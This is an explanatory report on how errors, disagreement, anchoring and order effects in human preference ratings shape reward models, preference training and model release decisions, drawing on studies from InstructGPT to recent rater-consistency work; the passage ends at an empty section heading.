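# How Noisy Human Ratings Affect Which AI Outputs Are Kept for Training and Release

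## How human comparisons decide which outputs are kept

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can produce many different answers to the same prompt. Its developers must decide which ones it should give more often. When a task has a checkable result, such as a sum or a piece of code that must pass a test, a program can decide. For much of the rest, developers ask people, called raters here, to read two answers and pick the better one. Raters make mistakes, which affect any decision based on their choices.

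Lambert gives a typical case in *Lecture 8* of a course on this kind of training. In February 2025, two models received the prompt "Write me a short poem about an optimistic goldfish." One poem was in neat rhyming couplets. The other rhymed more loosely and played on the old idea that goldfish have a three-second memory, so every lap of the bowl feels new. Neither poem is correct or incorrect. A rater who picks the second makes one pairwise comparison, which the developer stores as a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer.

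The developer can use that record in three ways. The first is to train the model on it directly, which makes text like the second poem more likely and text like the first less likely. The second is to train a reward model, which learns from many thousands of comparisons to score any answer, including answers that no person will ever read. The third is to count such choices to help decide which of two versions of a chatbot to release to the public.

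*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) shows how widely a small group's choices can affect a model's training and evaluation. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. The contractors ranked outputs for some 33,000 prompts, and the team fitted a reward model to those rankings. The next stage of training used 31,000 prompts with no human labels, only the reward model's scores. The team also used those scores to choose which saved copy of an intermediate model to keep. Contractors' preference was the main measure of success for the final models. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3, its predecessor, 85% of the time.

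The contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time, so each ranking produced 6 to 36 pairs. A rater who mistakenly puts the best of nine answers last reverses eight pairs. Ouyang and colleagues found that pairs from the same ranking were so closely related that shuffling them into a single pool made the reward model overfit, meaning that it memorised its examples and predicted new ones badly. Such a dataset contains fewer separate judgements than pairs.

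People also compare whole models in public. Lambert shows a ChatGPT screen where the user chooses between side-by-side answers from two test versions. Arena, a website where visitors vote on answers from competing models, now sells such tests to companies, and its annualized revenue reached about $100 million in 2026.

### Why developers ask for comparisons

If a developer asks for marks out of ten instead of comparisons, raters have no shared definition of a seven. A strict rater and a lenient one will give the same poem different marks, but they may still agree on which of two poems is better. *Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982) presents pairs as a design for experiments that have no natural measuring scale. Bradley came to the method through food tasting, where pairs also help because tasting two samples is less tiring than tasting ten.

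The modern use of human comparisons in AI owes much to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). In its experiments, people watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games, and judged which behaviour was better. People found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. The evidence that comparisons also teach a model better is mixed. On the robot tasks, a reward model that learned from comparisons did much better than one that learned from exact scores supplied by a program, but on the Atari games neither was consistently better.

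For chatbot answers, the evidence that comparisons work better than scores is weaker than their wide use suggests. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 people on a graduate computing course judge 720 pairs of answers twice, once by scoring each answer from 1 to 5 and once by choosing between the two. Raters agreed with one another about equally well in both formats, and the study found no evidence that comparisons gave better data. The same person's scores and choices agreed on only 60% of pairs, counting "no preference" as a separate answer. The study was small, with two raters per item and deliberately loose instructions about what "quality" meant, but it tested chatbot answers, which the robot experiments did not. The case for comparisons in chat probably rests more on convenience, since the standard training methods take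 pairs, than on proven accuracy.

Raters often also record how strongly they prefer an answer. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale from "A is far better" to "B is far better", with no option for a tie. But Lambert reports that almost everyone reduces these grades to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, so a slight preference counts as much as a strong one.

### The Bradley-Terry model

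To turn a pile of choices into scores, a developer has to assume something about how quality leads to choices. The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives every answer a number q for its quality and sets the chance that a rater picks A over B at

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(qA − qB)))

where exp is the exponential function. A few values show how the curve behaves.

| Quality gap (qA − qB) | Rater picks A | Rater picks B |
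|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 38% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 2 | 88% | 12% |

The model predicts that some raters will pick B even when A is better, mostly when the pair is close. For 300 pairs, with 100 at each of the gaps 0.5, 1 and 2, it predicts about 77 wrong choices, about half of them at the 0.5 gap. Many wrong choices in a dataset may therefore be due to close pairs rather than careless raters.

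The formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, points out that adding the same amount to the score of every answer to one prompt therefore changes none of the probabilities. A poem that scores 3 is not necessarily better than a legal summary that scores 2, because the scores only rank answers to the same prompt.

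The idea dates back to at least 1927, when the Chicago psychologist Thurstone observed in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* that a person shown the same two specimens on different occasions does not always give the same verdict. Thurstone supposed that the perceived excellence of a specimen, such as a sample of handwriting, varies between occasions in a bell curve around a typical value. How often one specimen beats another then indicates the distance between their typical values. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their version in 1952, using a slightly different curve that gives very similar results in practice. Bradley credits Ernst Zermelo with developing it first, in 1929, while working on chess tournaments. Elo ratings in chess still rely on the same logic, with the difference in points between two players used to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

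The model fits people imperfectly. It predicts that rater errors fall towards zero as the gap widens, but real raters still misread and misclick when the choice is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. This lowers the 88% in the table to 84% and caps the figure at 95%, however wide the gap. People also choose in circles, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, which no single set of scores can reproduce. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) attributes this to raters using different criteria in different comparisons.

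A deeper problem is that the model gives each answer one q, shared by all raters. Bradley and Terry warned about this in their paper with an example in which two people tasted roast pork from pigs on three diets. The first taster chose diet 1 in one of its ten comparisons, and the second chose it in seven of ten. Diet 1 was the second taster's favourite, but it comes last when the results are pooled. The same thing happens when people rate AI outputs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that the score from pooled comparisons depends on how the developer sampled and combined them, and is not a neutral "human preference".

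### From choices to kept outputs

A reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced so that it outputs a single score for a prompt and an answer. The developer adjusts it until the answers raters chose tend to score above the ones they rejected. For each pair, the Bradley-Terry formula converts the model's two scores into a probability that the rater would make the choice they made, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the chosen answer scores two points above the rejected one, the penalty is 0.13. If it scores two points below, the penalty is 2.13. A wrong label on an easy pair therefore produces a large penalty, and training shifts the scores to reduce it.

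Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses those scores to train the language model. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm also penalises the language model for moving far from its starting point, because the reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those it learned from. RLHF needs few human judgements relative to the amount of training. Christiano and colleagues used roughly 1,300 comparisons and 4 million frames of play to teach a program to keep level with other cars in the Atari racing game Enduro, so each comparison, right or wrong, affected the scores of thousands of frames that nobody judged.

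Direct preference optimisation (DPO) leaves out the separate reward model. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed that the language model's own probabilities can serve as the score. An answer's implied reward is proportional to the logarithm of how much more likely the model has become to write it than it was before training. With this reward in the Bradley-Terry formula, the developer can train on the pairs directly. Each step raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with the largest steps on pairs that the model currently ranks the other way from the rater. If the rater chose the worse goldfish poem, DPO trains the model to write that one. This report calls both DPO and training with a separate reward model "preference training".

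In best-of-N selection, the model writes N answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used an N as large as 60,000 in one experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Best-of-N selection doesn't require changing the model, but a developer can also keep the top answers and train on them, a technique called rejection sampling. A textbook chapter from Manning describes rejection sampling as one of the most widely used and least documented techniques in the field. Both methods rely on the reward model's ranking, so an answer can win because its score is too high by chance, and this becomes more likely as N grows. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every answer correctly is the best possible one for best-of-N selection, but also shows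 that it can do worse than a less accurate one when used for reinforcement learning.

### Random error and shared error

True quality means how good an answer is by the standard the developer intends to apply. A rating can miss it in two ways, and a simple sum keeps them apart:

rating = true quality + shared error + random error

Random error varies independently from one rater to the next. A tired rater comparing two poems skims the second and picks the first, when another rater, or the same one the next morning, would have picked the second. Thurstone's fluctuating judgements are an example. Shared error pushes many raters in the same direction. Suppose a question about drug doses gets a fluent, confident wrong answer and a hesitant right one. Raters with no medical training may mostly choose the fluent answer, and hiring more of them will not help. Thurstone anticipated this problem.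 He considered it safe to extend the method from one observer to a group only if the group is not split by prejudices about particular features of a specimen.

In the Bradley-Terry model, adding raters makes the wrong verdict more likely when they share a bias large enough to reverse their preference. Suppose the right answer scores 1 point higher than the wrong one, so that each rater picks it 73% of the time. If nine raters err independently, the majority picks it 93% of the time. But if every rater also gives the wrong answer 2 extra points for its fluent style, the gap becomes −1. Each rater then picks the right answer 27% of the time, and the majority of nine picks it only 7% of the time.

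When a reward model is trained on human comparisons, random errors on similar pairs partly cancel, though the model needs more data to compensate. Errors that raters share form a pattern that the model learns. If raters tend to favor fluent answers, the model will reward fluency as well as accuracy, and preference training will then produce more of both. A release test may also miss this bias if its voters have it too.

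In the InstructGPT study, Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted the choices of unfamiliar raters 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for raters whose choices were used in training. This is good evidence that the models learned patterns common across raters, not just individual quirks. But raters share errors as well as a sense of true quality, and accuracy measured against their choices cannot separate the two.

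## How often raters disagree, and what disagreement means

Developers can rarely check a rating against true quality, so they check it against other ratings. The usual measure is the agreement rate, the share of comparisons on which two raters pick the same answer. Two raters who chose by flipping coins would have an agreement rate of about 50%.

Ouyang and colleagues reported in 2022 that InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another on 73% of comparisons. OpenAI hired a second group without the screening test that the first group had passed, and they agreed 77% of the time, so screening evidently did not make raters agree more.

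*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) found much the same for summaries of Reddit posts. Hired raters agreed with one another 72% of the time and the researchers 73%, so inexperience cannot fully explain the disagreement. The researchers' agreement fell to about 65% on the hardest comparisons, between two summaries from the same model, and rose to about 80% on the easiest, between a model's summary and a person's. It reached about 95% when they discussed the comparisons, though discussion can lead people to conform as well as to correct their mistakes.

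A lower figure comes from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of about 162,000 comparisons of chatbot answers. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers who made the dataset about 63% of the time on average, across about 320 examples. This figure does not measure how often the crowdworkers agreed with one another. Anthropic let the crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and selected them for the quality of their writing, not for agreement.

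More recent figures vary widely with the task. In *TaP* (2025), people agreed on nearly 80% of 300 pairs of answers. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people who judged which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed only 56% of the time. Agreement also depends on how ties are counted. In the student study by Dsouza and Kovatchev, two raters agreed on 59% of pairs if "no preference" counted as a separate answer, and on 81% if it counted as compatible with either choice.

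Researchers therefore often report kappa, which rescales agreement so that 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. InstructGPT's 73% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.46 if raters picked the first and second answer equally often. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), caregivers and experts who compared replies for dementia care had a kappa of 0.52, so raters with relevant experience did not reach consensus there either.

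### Raters who change their minds

Differences in what raters want can explain why two of them disagree, but not why one rater, shown the same pair of answers twice, picks a different answer the second time.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) measured how often raters change their own choices. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history, with one answer in each pair written with access to personal information about them and the other without. Three days later, ten of the participants judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

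| First judgement | Same answer preferred three days later | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 74% |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 59% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68% |

These people were judging answers to their own questions, so they did not have to guess what another user wanted. But the sample is small, so the margin of error on the 68% is at least 11 percentage points either way, and the gap between "much" and "slightly" could be due to chance. A switch to "about the same" also counted as a change, so some of the remaining 32% may not be outright reversals.

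Because of this gap, the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" pairs. Most developers give slight preferences the same weight as strong ones.

Raters are similarly inconsistent when they aren't asked which answer they prefer. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people scored how similar two answers were, and later saw some pairs again in reverse order. They gave exactly the same overall score in 16 of 24 cases. An exact score is harder to repeat than a choice between two answers, so this figure is not directly comparable with the 68%.

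### What agreement implies about accuracy

Suppose that two raters err independently and that each picks the better answer with probability p. They agree when both are right, which has probability p², or when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)². So

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If raters do better than chance, this gives

p = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

Agreement of 73% implies that each rater is right about 84% of the time, and agreement of 63% implies about 76%. Accuracy is higher than agreement because one rater's mistake is enough to make the two disagree. The same formula applies to one person on two occasions. If the participants in the memory study had a usual favourite in each pair, 68% agreement means they picked it 80% of the time.

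The formula assumes that both raters are equally accurate, which is doubtful for the 63% figure. If Anthropic's researchers were always right, the crowdworkers were right 63% of the time, not the 76% the formula gives. Methods that estimate each rater's reliability separately avoid this assumption.

The formula also assumes that every pair is equally hard. Suppose raters are always right on the easy half of the pairs and guess on the other half. They will agree on 75% of pairs, so the formula gives an accuracy of 85%, but their true accuracy is 75%. Real datasets mix easy and hard pairs, so the 84% for InstructGPT is probably too high.

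Shared error is a worse problem. In the earlier drug-dose example, a shared taste for fluent answers left each rater only 27% likely to pick the right one. Two such raters agree on 61% of comparisons, as often as two raters who are right 73% of the time. Agreement shows how consistently raters choose, but not whether they choose the better answer. Anthropic's crowdworkers, for example, often preferred answers with web links that did not work, and two raters who share that preference can both choose the worse answer.

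*Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports a partial check on whether raters err independently. Using the majority choice of three raters instead of one rater's choice raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If raters and researchers were all equally accurate and erred independently, agreement would have risen to about 78%, so the raters' errors seem to have been largely independent. But the check uses the researchers' choices as the reference, so it cannot detect mistakes that raters and researchers shared. The researchers had also trained the raters and kept only those who agreed with them often enough.

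### How many labels are wrong

The label noise rate is the share of comparisons in a dataset whose recorded winner is the worse answer. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimated label noise in five public datasets to motivate a training method that tolerates wrong labels.

| Dataset | Who judged | Items | Flagged as possibly wrong |
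|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

Pan and colleagues got these figures by running Cleanlab, not by having people recheck the labels. Cleanlab is an open-source program that compares each label with a model's prediction and flags the labels that the model confidently contradicts. The figures therefore depend on how predictable the labels are, and a label that is hard to predict can still be correct.

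Suppose 60% of raters like short answers, 40% like long ones, and everyone reports their taste accurately. The model learns to predict that short answers will win, and the program may flag the minority's choices as errors. The program can also miss real errors. If nearly every rater is fooled by answers with broken links, the model learns to favour those answers too, and the program is more likely to flag the ratings of the few people who noticed the problem.

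The method is also weak for comparison data. HH-RLHF's 321,600 items are about twice its number of comparisons, which suggests that Pan and colleagues entered each answer separately, labelled as good or bad. But a decent answer can lose to a better one, and its "bad" label then looks like a mistake if the answer is assessed alone. The flagged share of SHP, which is based on votes for Reddit comments, is close to the 50% one might expect if a single comment revealed almost nothing about its label. HelpSteer's raters scored answers one at a time, so its labels suit this kind of check better. The gap between 4% and 48% is therefore poor evidence that HelpSteer's raters were more careful.

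For HH-RLHF, the 63% agreement between researchers and crowdworkers provides a rough check on the 39% estimate. About 24% of labels would be wrong if both groups were equally accurate, and 37% if the researchers were always right. The 39% estimate is probably too high if it is meant to count only plain mistakes.

### Error, taste or no preference

The right response to a disagreement depends on its cause. If one rater made a mistake, asking more people will help. More raters won't settle a difference in taste, because someone still has to decide whose taste the model should serve. If neither rater had a real preference, their choices don't reflect quality, and the developer would do better to discard them.

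Standard reward models treat disagreement as random error around a single true score. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) challenged this using two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers. Raters preferred different answers on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, even after the researchers left out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. On 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2, some raters strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other.

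Zhang and colleagues then read samples of these pairs to find out why people disagreed, allowing more than one cause per pair. The most common cause was length, in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. For example, one user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and got one answer of 356 words and another of 53. Sensible people might prefer either. Mistakes in the answers, which some raters miss or mind less than others, played a part in only 14% and 24% of the samples, respectively. The researchers concluded that most disagreements come from individual taste, not rater error.

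On this view, a developer who keeps only the majority's choice throws away information about what people want. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues for publishing every rater's choices and recruiting raters who reflect the population the model will serve.

Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, question whether a prompt should have a single winning answer. Their example is the date of Malaysia's independence. Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia, which includes Sabah and Sarawak, was formed in 1963, so either year can be a reasonable answer. In their study, 20 Malaysians judged answers to 107 prompts, most of them on value-laden local topics. Each prompt had three answers and three judges, who could accept as many answers as they liked. On 79% of prompts, at least two answers won majority approval.

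This is good evidence that labeling answers "chosen" and "rejected" can make an acceptable answer look bad, but weaker evidence of distinct cultural viewpoints. Participants accepted 65% of the answers they saw. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more approved answers, close to the observed 79%. Participants' written reasons, some of which reflected local or practical concerns, better support the cultural explanation. People can also accept two answers and still clearly prefer one.

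Some disagreement comes from how the question is asked, which a developer can change. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), raters agreed 62% of the time when they gave one overall preference, but 69% on helpfulness and 67% on safety when they judged the two separately. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three raters compared outputs on four set criteria and all gave the same label to 70 of 100 items, although they had four labels to choose from. Dsouza and Kovatchev found that most pairs on which students disagreed sharply when choosing between answers did not cause disagreement when students scored each answer separately. If disagreement came mainly from fixed differences in taste, the two sets of pairs should overlap more.

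### Whether raters have a preference at all

Zhang and colleagues inferred people's reasons from the answers they chose. But a single choice of the long necklace answer doesn't show whether a person consistently prefers detail or would pick the short answer another day. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many ratings do not reflect a settled preference. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were often only weakly related. Some people have no opinion but answer anyway. Others form one on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so their answers are open to anchoring, which means being influenced by something they have just seen.

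Ghafouri and colleagues' most striking result comes from PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. They called a person inconsistent if that person's ratings varied a lot among prompts on the same theme, compared with random sets of the same person's ratings. When they removed the more inconsistent half of the raters, the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The people who remained had rated prompts 13 points more harmful, on average, than the people removed. If the removed ratings were errors, they leaned towards leniency, so they would not cancel out as random errors would.

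However, this measure of inconsistency compares a person's ratings of different prompts, not repeated ratings of the same prompt. Someone who rates a mild question about self-harm 20 and a dangerous one 90 counts as less consistent than someone who rates both 90, but may be the better judge. The study also doesn't report how many verdicts would flip if a random half of the raters were removed. Its appendix describes a simulation with five raters at a time, in which 17 prompts flipped when only the consistent half was used and 11 when only the inconsistent half was used. It doesn't explain how these counts lead to 18.6%. The result shows that harm labels depend heavily on who does the rating, but it doesn't show that the removed ratings were meaningless.

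There is little evidence on how consistently people score the same answer when they see it more than once. In PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot answers, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which the same person scored the same answer to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. One person gave a polite reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers judged that 25 of the 44 cases reflected no real preference. But they selected all 44 for being inconsistent, so the cases don't show how common inconsistency is. Their broader estimates of inconsistency, based on similar prompts in PRISM, also conflict. The main analysis gave 20%, while a robustness check with the same cut-offs gave 55%. A separate test of how wording affects harm ratings used only seven pairs of prompts.

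A rater can score inconsistently on a 100-point scale and still pick the same winner of a pair every time. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choices between answers of clearly different quality probably reflect stable preferences. They leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model. In the summarisation project, leaving out raters with poor agreement did not help.

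The memory study is smaller but gives more direct evidence, because it repeated actual comparisons and did not select them for inconsistency. Its results suggest that much disagreement on close pairs comes from people who could have chosen either option. Taste more plausibly explains disagreement on the pairs in Zhang and colleagues' data where raters had strong, opposite preferences.

A developer could investigate why raters disagree by having several of them judge the same pairs twice. Raters who stick to opposite choices probably have different tastes or understand the question differently, while raters who switch have weak preferences or made a mistake. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of items would add about $250 to a $5,000 rating budget. Repeats would not reveal that a rater always takes "helpful" to mean "detailed", because that rater's choices would look consistent.

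## Anchoring, order and suggestion

Asking a rater the same question twice shows whether the answer is consistent, but a consistent answer can still depend on how the developer asks. Survey researchers have known this for decades. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) note in *Annotation Sensitivity* that people answer differently when asked whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertising than when asked whether it should "allow" it.

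Besides wording, people who rate AI outputs can be influenced by an example answer, a number or an AI's suggestion, and by which answer they read first. If every rater sees the same screen, they all share the resulting error.

### A reference answer marked 100

In *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh (2020) tested anchoring in ratings of chatbot replies. They recruited 77 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker read 50 sets of replies from three chatbots to Reddit conversations. The workers used any numbers they liked to score the replies for readability (how fluent and easy to understand they were) and coherence (how well they fitted the conversation).

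About half the workers also saw a reference reply marked 100 for both qualities, while the rest saw neither the reply nor the number. The researchers varied whether the two questions appeared on the same screen too, which made four groups of 18 to 22 people. They measured consistency with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters' scores match perfectly.

| Screen | Reference reply | Mean rating | Consistency on readability | Consistency on coherence |
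|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both questions | None | 58.9 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Both questions | Marked 100 | 72.9 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| One question | None | 61.3 | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| One question | Marked 100 | 69.0 | 0.84 | 0.73 |

With both questions on one screen, the reference reply raised the mean rating from 58.9 to 72.9, about a third of the way to 100. Consistency on readability rose from 0.74 to 0.92, which a developer could easily mistake for better data. But raters who all move towards the same number will agree more, whether or not that number is right. The chatbots' replies were the same in every group, and the study had no measure of their true quality, so there is no evidence that 72.9 was closer to the truth than 58.9.

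The reference reply may also have made ratings more consistent. When people can use any numbers, one worker's "good" might be 10 and another's 500, and a scored example gives them a common scale. Santhanam and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate the effect of the number from that of the example text. That would require one group that saw only the text and another that saw only the number. Consistency did not rise everywhere, and for readability it fell slightly when each question had its own screen. With about 20 people per group, some of this unevenness could be chance.

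### What a comparison cancels

Asking raters to choose between two answers removes the kind of anchoring that shifts both scores equally. Suppose a number on the screen adds 14 points to every score a rater gives. Answers that would have scored 60 and 50 now score 74 and 64, but the gap is still 10. The Bradley-Terry model predicts the rater's choice from that gap alone, so its prediction stays the same.

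An anchor that pulls scores towards 100 doesn't cancel out as fully when two answers are compared. If both scores move a third of the way to 100, 60 becomes 73 and 50 becomes 67. The better answer still scores higher, but the gap has shrunk from 10 points to 7, so a careless error is more likely to reverse the choice.

Anything that favours one answer over the other remains. A visible reference answer helps whichever candidate resembles it. A preselected button helps the option it marks, and a suggested verdict helps the answer it names. Display order helps whichever answer is in the position that raters favour. If being shown first is worth b points, then

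P(A beats B when A is first) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(qA − qB + b)))

and when A is second, b counts against it. The table shows what happens when A is better by 1 point.

| Value of being first (b) | Rater picks A when A is first | Rater picks A when A is second | Average over both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 82% | 62% | 72% |
| 2 | 95% | 27% | 61% |

A small preference for the first answer does little harm on average if each order is equally common, but a large one makes the choice depend more on position than on quality.

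People tend to favor options in certain positions, though not always the same position. Carney and Banaji (2012) found in *First Is Best* that people were more likely to choose the first of two consumer items shown in quick succession. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, recounts a 1970s experiment by Nisbett and Wilson with the opposite result. Shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and none mentioned position as a reason. In *Human–AI collaboration*, people choosing between two AI agents tended to pick the first if they filled in a questionnaire before choosing, and the second if they chose straight away.

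None of these experiments showed raters chatbot answers side by side. Position may matter less in that format because raters can look back and forth. But the favoured position can change with the task, so a developer can't correct for the effect by subtracting a fixed amount.

### Scores that depend on earlier items

Order also matters when raters score one item at a time. Wang and Pananjady (2022) studied this in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, using circles so that the right answer was known. They showed 240 online workers five circles of different sizes, one by one, and asked where each ranked in size among the five, on a scale of ten bands. Workers could not change earlier scores. Each of the 120 possible orders went to two workers.

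Workers scored the same circle differently depending on when it appeared. The two smallest circles scored higher when they came early than when they came late, and the largest scored lower. Workers seem to have started near the middle of the scale because they didn't know what was coming, and used the extremes only after seeing more circles.

Earlier items also changed the standard for later ones. In a second test, 50 workers scored five large circles after seeing either five small circles or the same five large ones. The large circles averaged 9.0 out of 10 among workers who had started with small circles and 6.8 among those who had started with large ones.

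Wang and Pananjady describe this behaviour with a simple rule:

score = rank among the items seen so far / (number of items seen so far + 1)

Here the smallest item has rank 1. The first item always scores 1/2, since there is nothing to compare it with. If the smallest of five circles comes first and the second smallest comes last, the first scores 1/2. The last has rank 2 among five, so it scores 2/6, or 1/3, although it is larger.

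The researchers showed this sequence to 50 people, and 40 of them gave scores that did not match the true order of those two circles. These 40 included 16 of the 25 people who correctly remembered that the last circle was larger. When the researchers swapped the two circles, only one person in 50 made the mistake.

The rule can also be used to correct the ranking. Multiplying the last circle's score of 1/3 by 6 gives 2, so it belongs second from the bottom among the five. Placing each item in turn this way recovers the true order if the scores contain no other error. Wang and Pananjady's version, which allows for random error, often ranked items better than the raw scores did, both in simulations and on their workers' data.

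Such a correction works only if earlier items shift raters' scores in the direction it assumes. *Sequential effects in preference decision* found that people liked a neutral photograph more after one they had enjoyed, whereas the large circles had lowered the scores that followed them. A correction designed for the circles would therefore increase the error in the photograph ratings.

Having raters compare two answers protects against part of this problem. If a run of excellent answers makes a rater stricter, the rater is stricter with both answers in the next pair, and the effect cancels. But a run of rambling answers can make the rater impatient with length, and then the longer answer in the next pair is less likely to be chosen.

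### Suggested answers

Developers increasingly have an AI propose a label and ask a person to check it. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested this practice with 350 people, who produced 7,000 annotations. Most of the experiment used 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and vaccination. Five people read each excerpt and chose which of 20 themes it contained, such as "mistrust or skepticism".

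One group worked without help. A second saw a list of themes suggested by GPT-4, a third saw the same list with a note that it came from an AI, and a fourth found the suggested themes already highlighted. The researchers also ran versions with a different model, Llama 3.1, and with conversations from Boston.

People took longer per excerpt with GPT-4's suggestions (between 66 and 79 seconds) than without them (54 seconds), although the groups with suggestions also had to answer an extra question about how useful the suggestions were. Those groups felt more confident in their answers.

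The raters also adopted most of the suggestions. A majority of the five raters chose 40% of GPT-4's labels without seeing them, and between 81% and 87% when the labels were on screen. All five raters chose a suggested label 8% of the time without help and 38% of the time when it was already highlighted. One theme, "basing decisions on data", went from 4 excerpts to 19, which could change what a health department concludes about why people get vaccinated.

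Schroeder and colleagues then used the majority's labels to test the AI that had made the suggestions. They measured its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses labels or adds wrong ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same comparison. The scores rose because people had copied the models' suggestions, not because the models had improved.

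Choosing themes is partly a matter of interpretation, so some of the suggestions may have been better than the labels people chose alone. The test can't show whether they were, because the score would have risen either way. The same problem would arise if a developer showed raters an AI judge's verdict before they compared two answers, then used their choices to measure how well the judge agreed with people.

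In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested how often people accept wrong suggestions in a task with known answers. They asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. People caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, which they could find by comparing the figure with a table, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for which figures count.

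Beck and colleagues also varied how much work it took to disagree with the AI. When people had to type in the right figure after rejecting a wrong one, they rejected fewer wrong figures. They also rejected fewer correct ones, so overall accuracy hardly changed, but their labels were more like the AI's. A bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants made no meaningful difference. The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show how many errors people missed because of anchoring and how many because the task was difficult.

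### Choices that people do not recognise

Wu's experiment suggests that asking people to explain their ratings is a weak way to catch bad ones. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset. After some of the choices, a new page showed one answer under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a reason. On four trials per person, the page showed the answer the person had rejected.

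People failed to point out 182 of the 200 swaps (91%), and 39 of the 50 participants missed all four of their swaps. One participant chose an answer that connected the name Lucifer with the planet Venus. The next page showed the other answer instead, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it for "specific and accurate information".

Only 42 of the 200 reasons clearly described the swapped answer. Another 69 described the answer the person had really chosen, 71 were too vague to match to either, and 18 pointed out the swap. Some people who didn't mention the swap may therefore have remembered their choice without noticing that the page contradicted it, while others may have noticed but not bothered to complain.

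Wu treats the result as a challenge to the idea that raters have stable preferences. But the swap came after the choice, so the experiment tests whether people know what they chose and can defend it, not whether the recorded label was wrong. A person can make a sound choice between two unfamiliar answers and forget it a second later, especially when the next page hides the alternative. The 91% figure is therefore not a label noise rate, and Wu doesn't treat it as one in a separate experiment on reward models trained with deliberately reversed labels.

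The result suggests that if a software fault recorded the wrong answer as the winner, raters asked to confirm their choices on the next page would probably miss most of the errors. Showing them both answers again might work better, but Wu did not test this.

### Changing the screen

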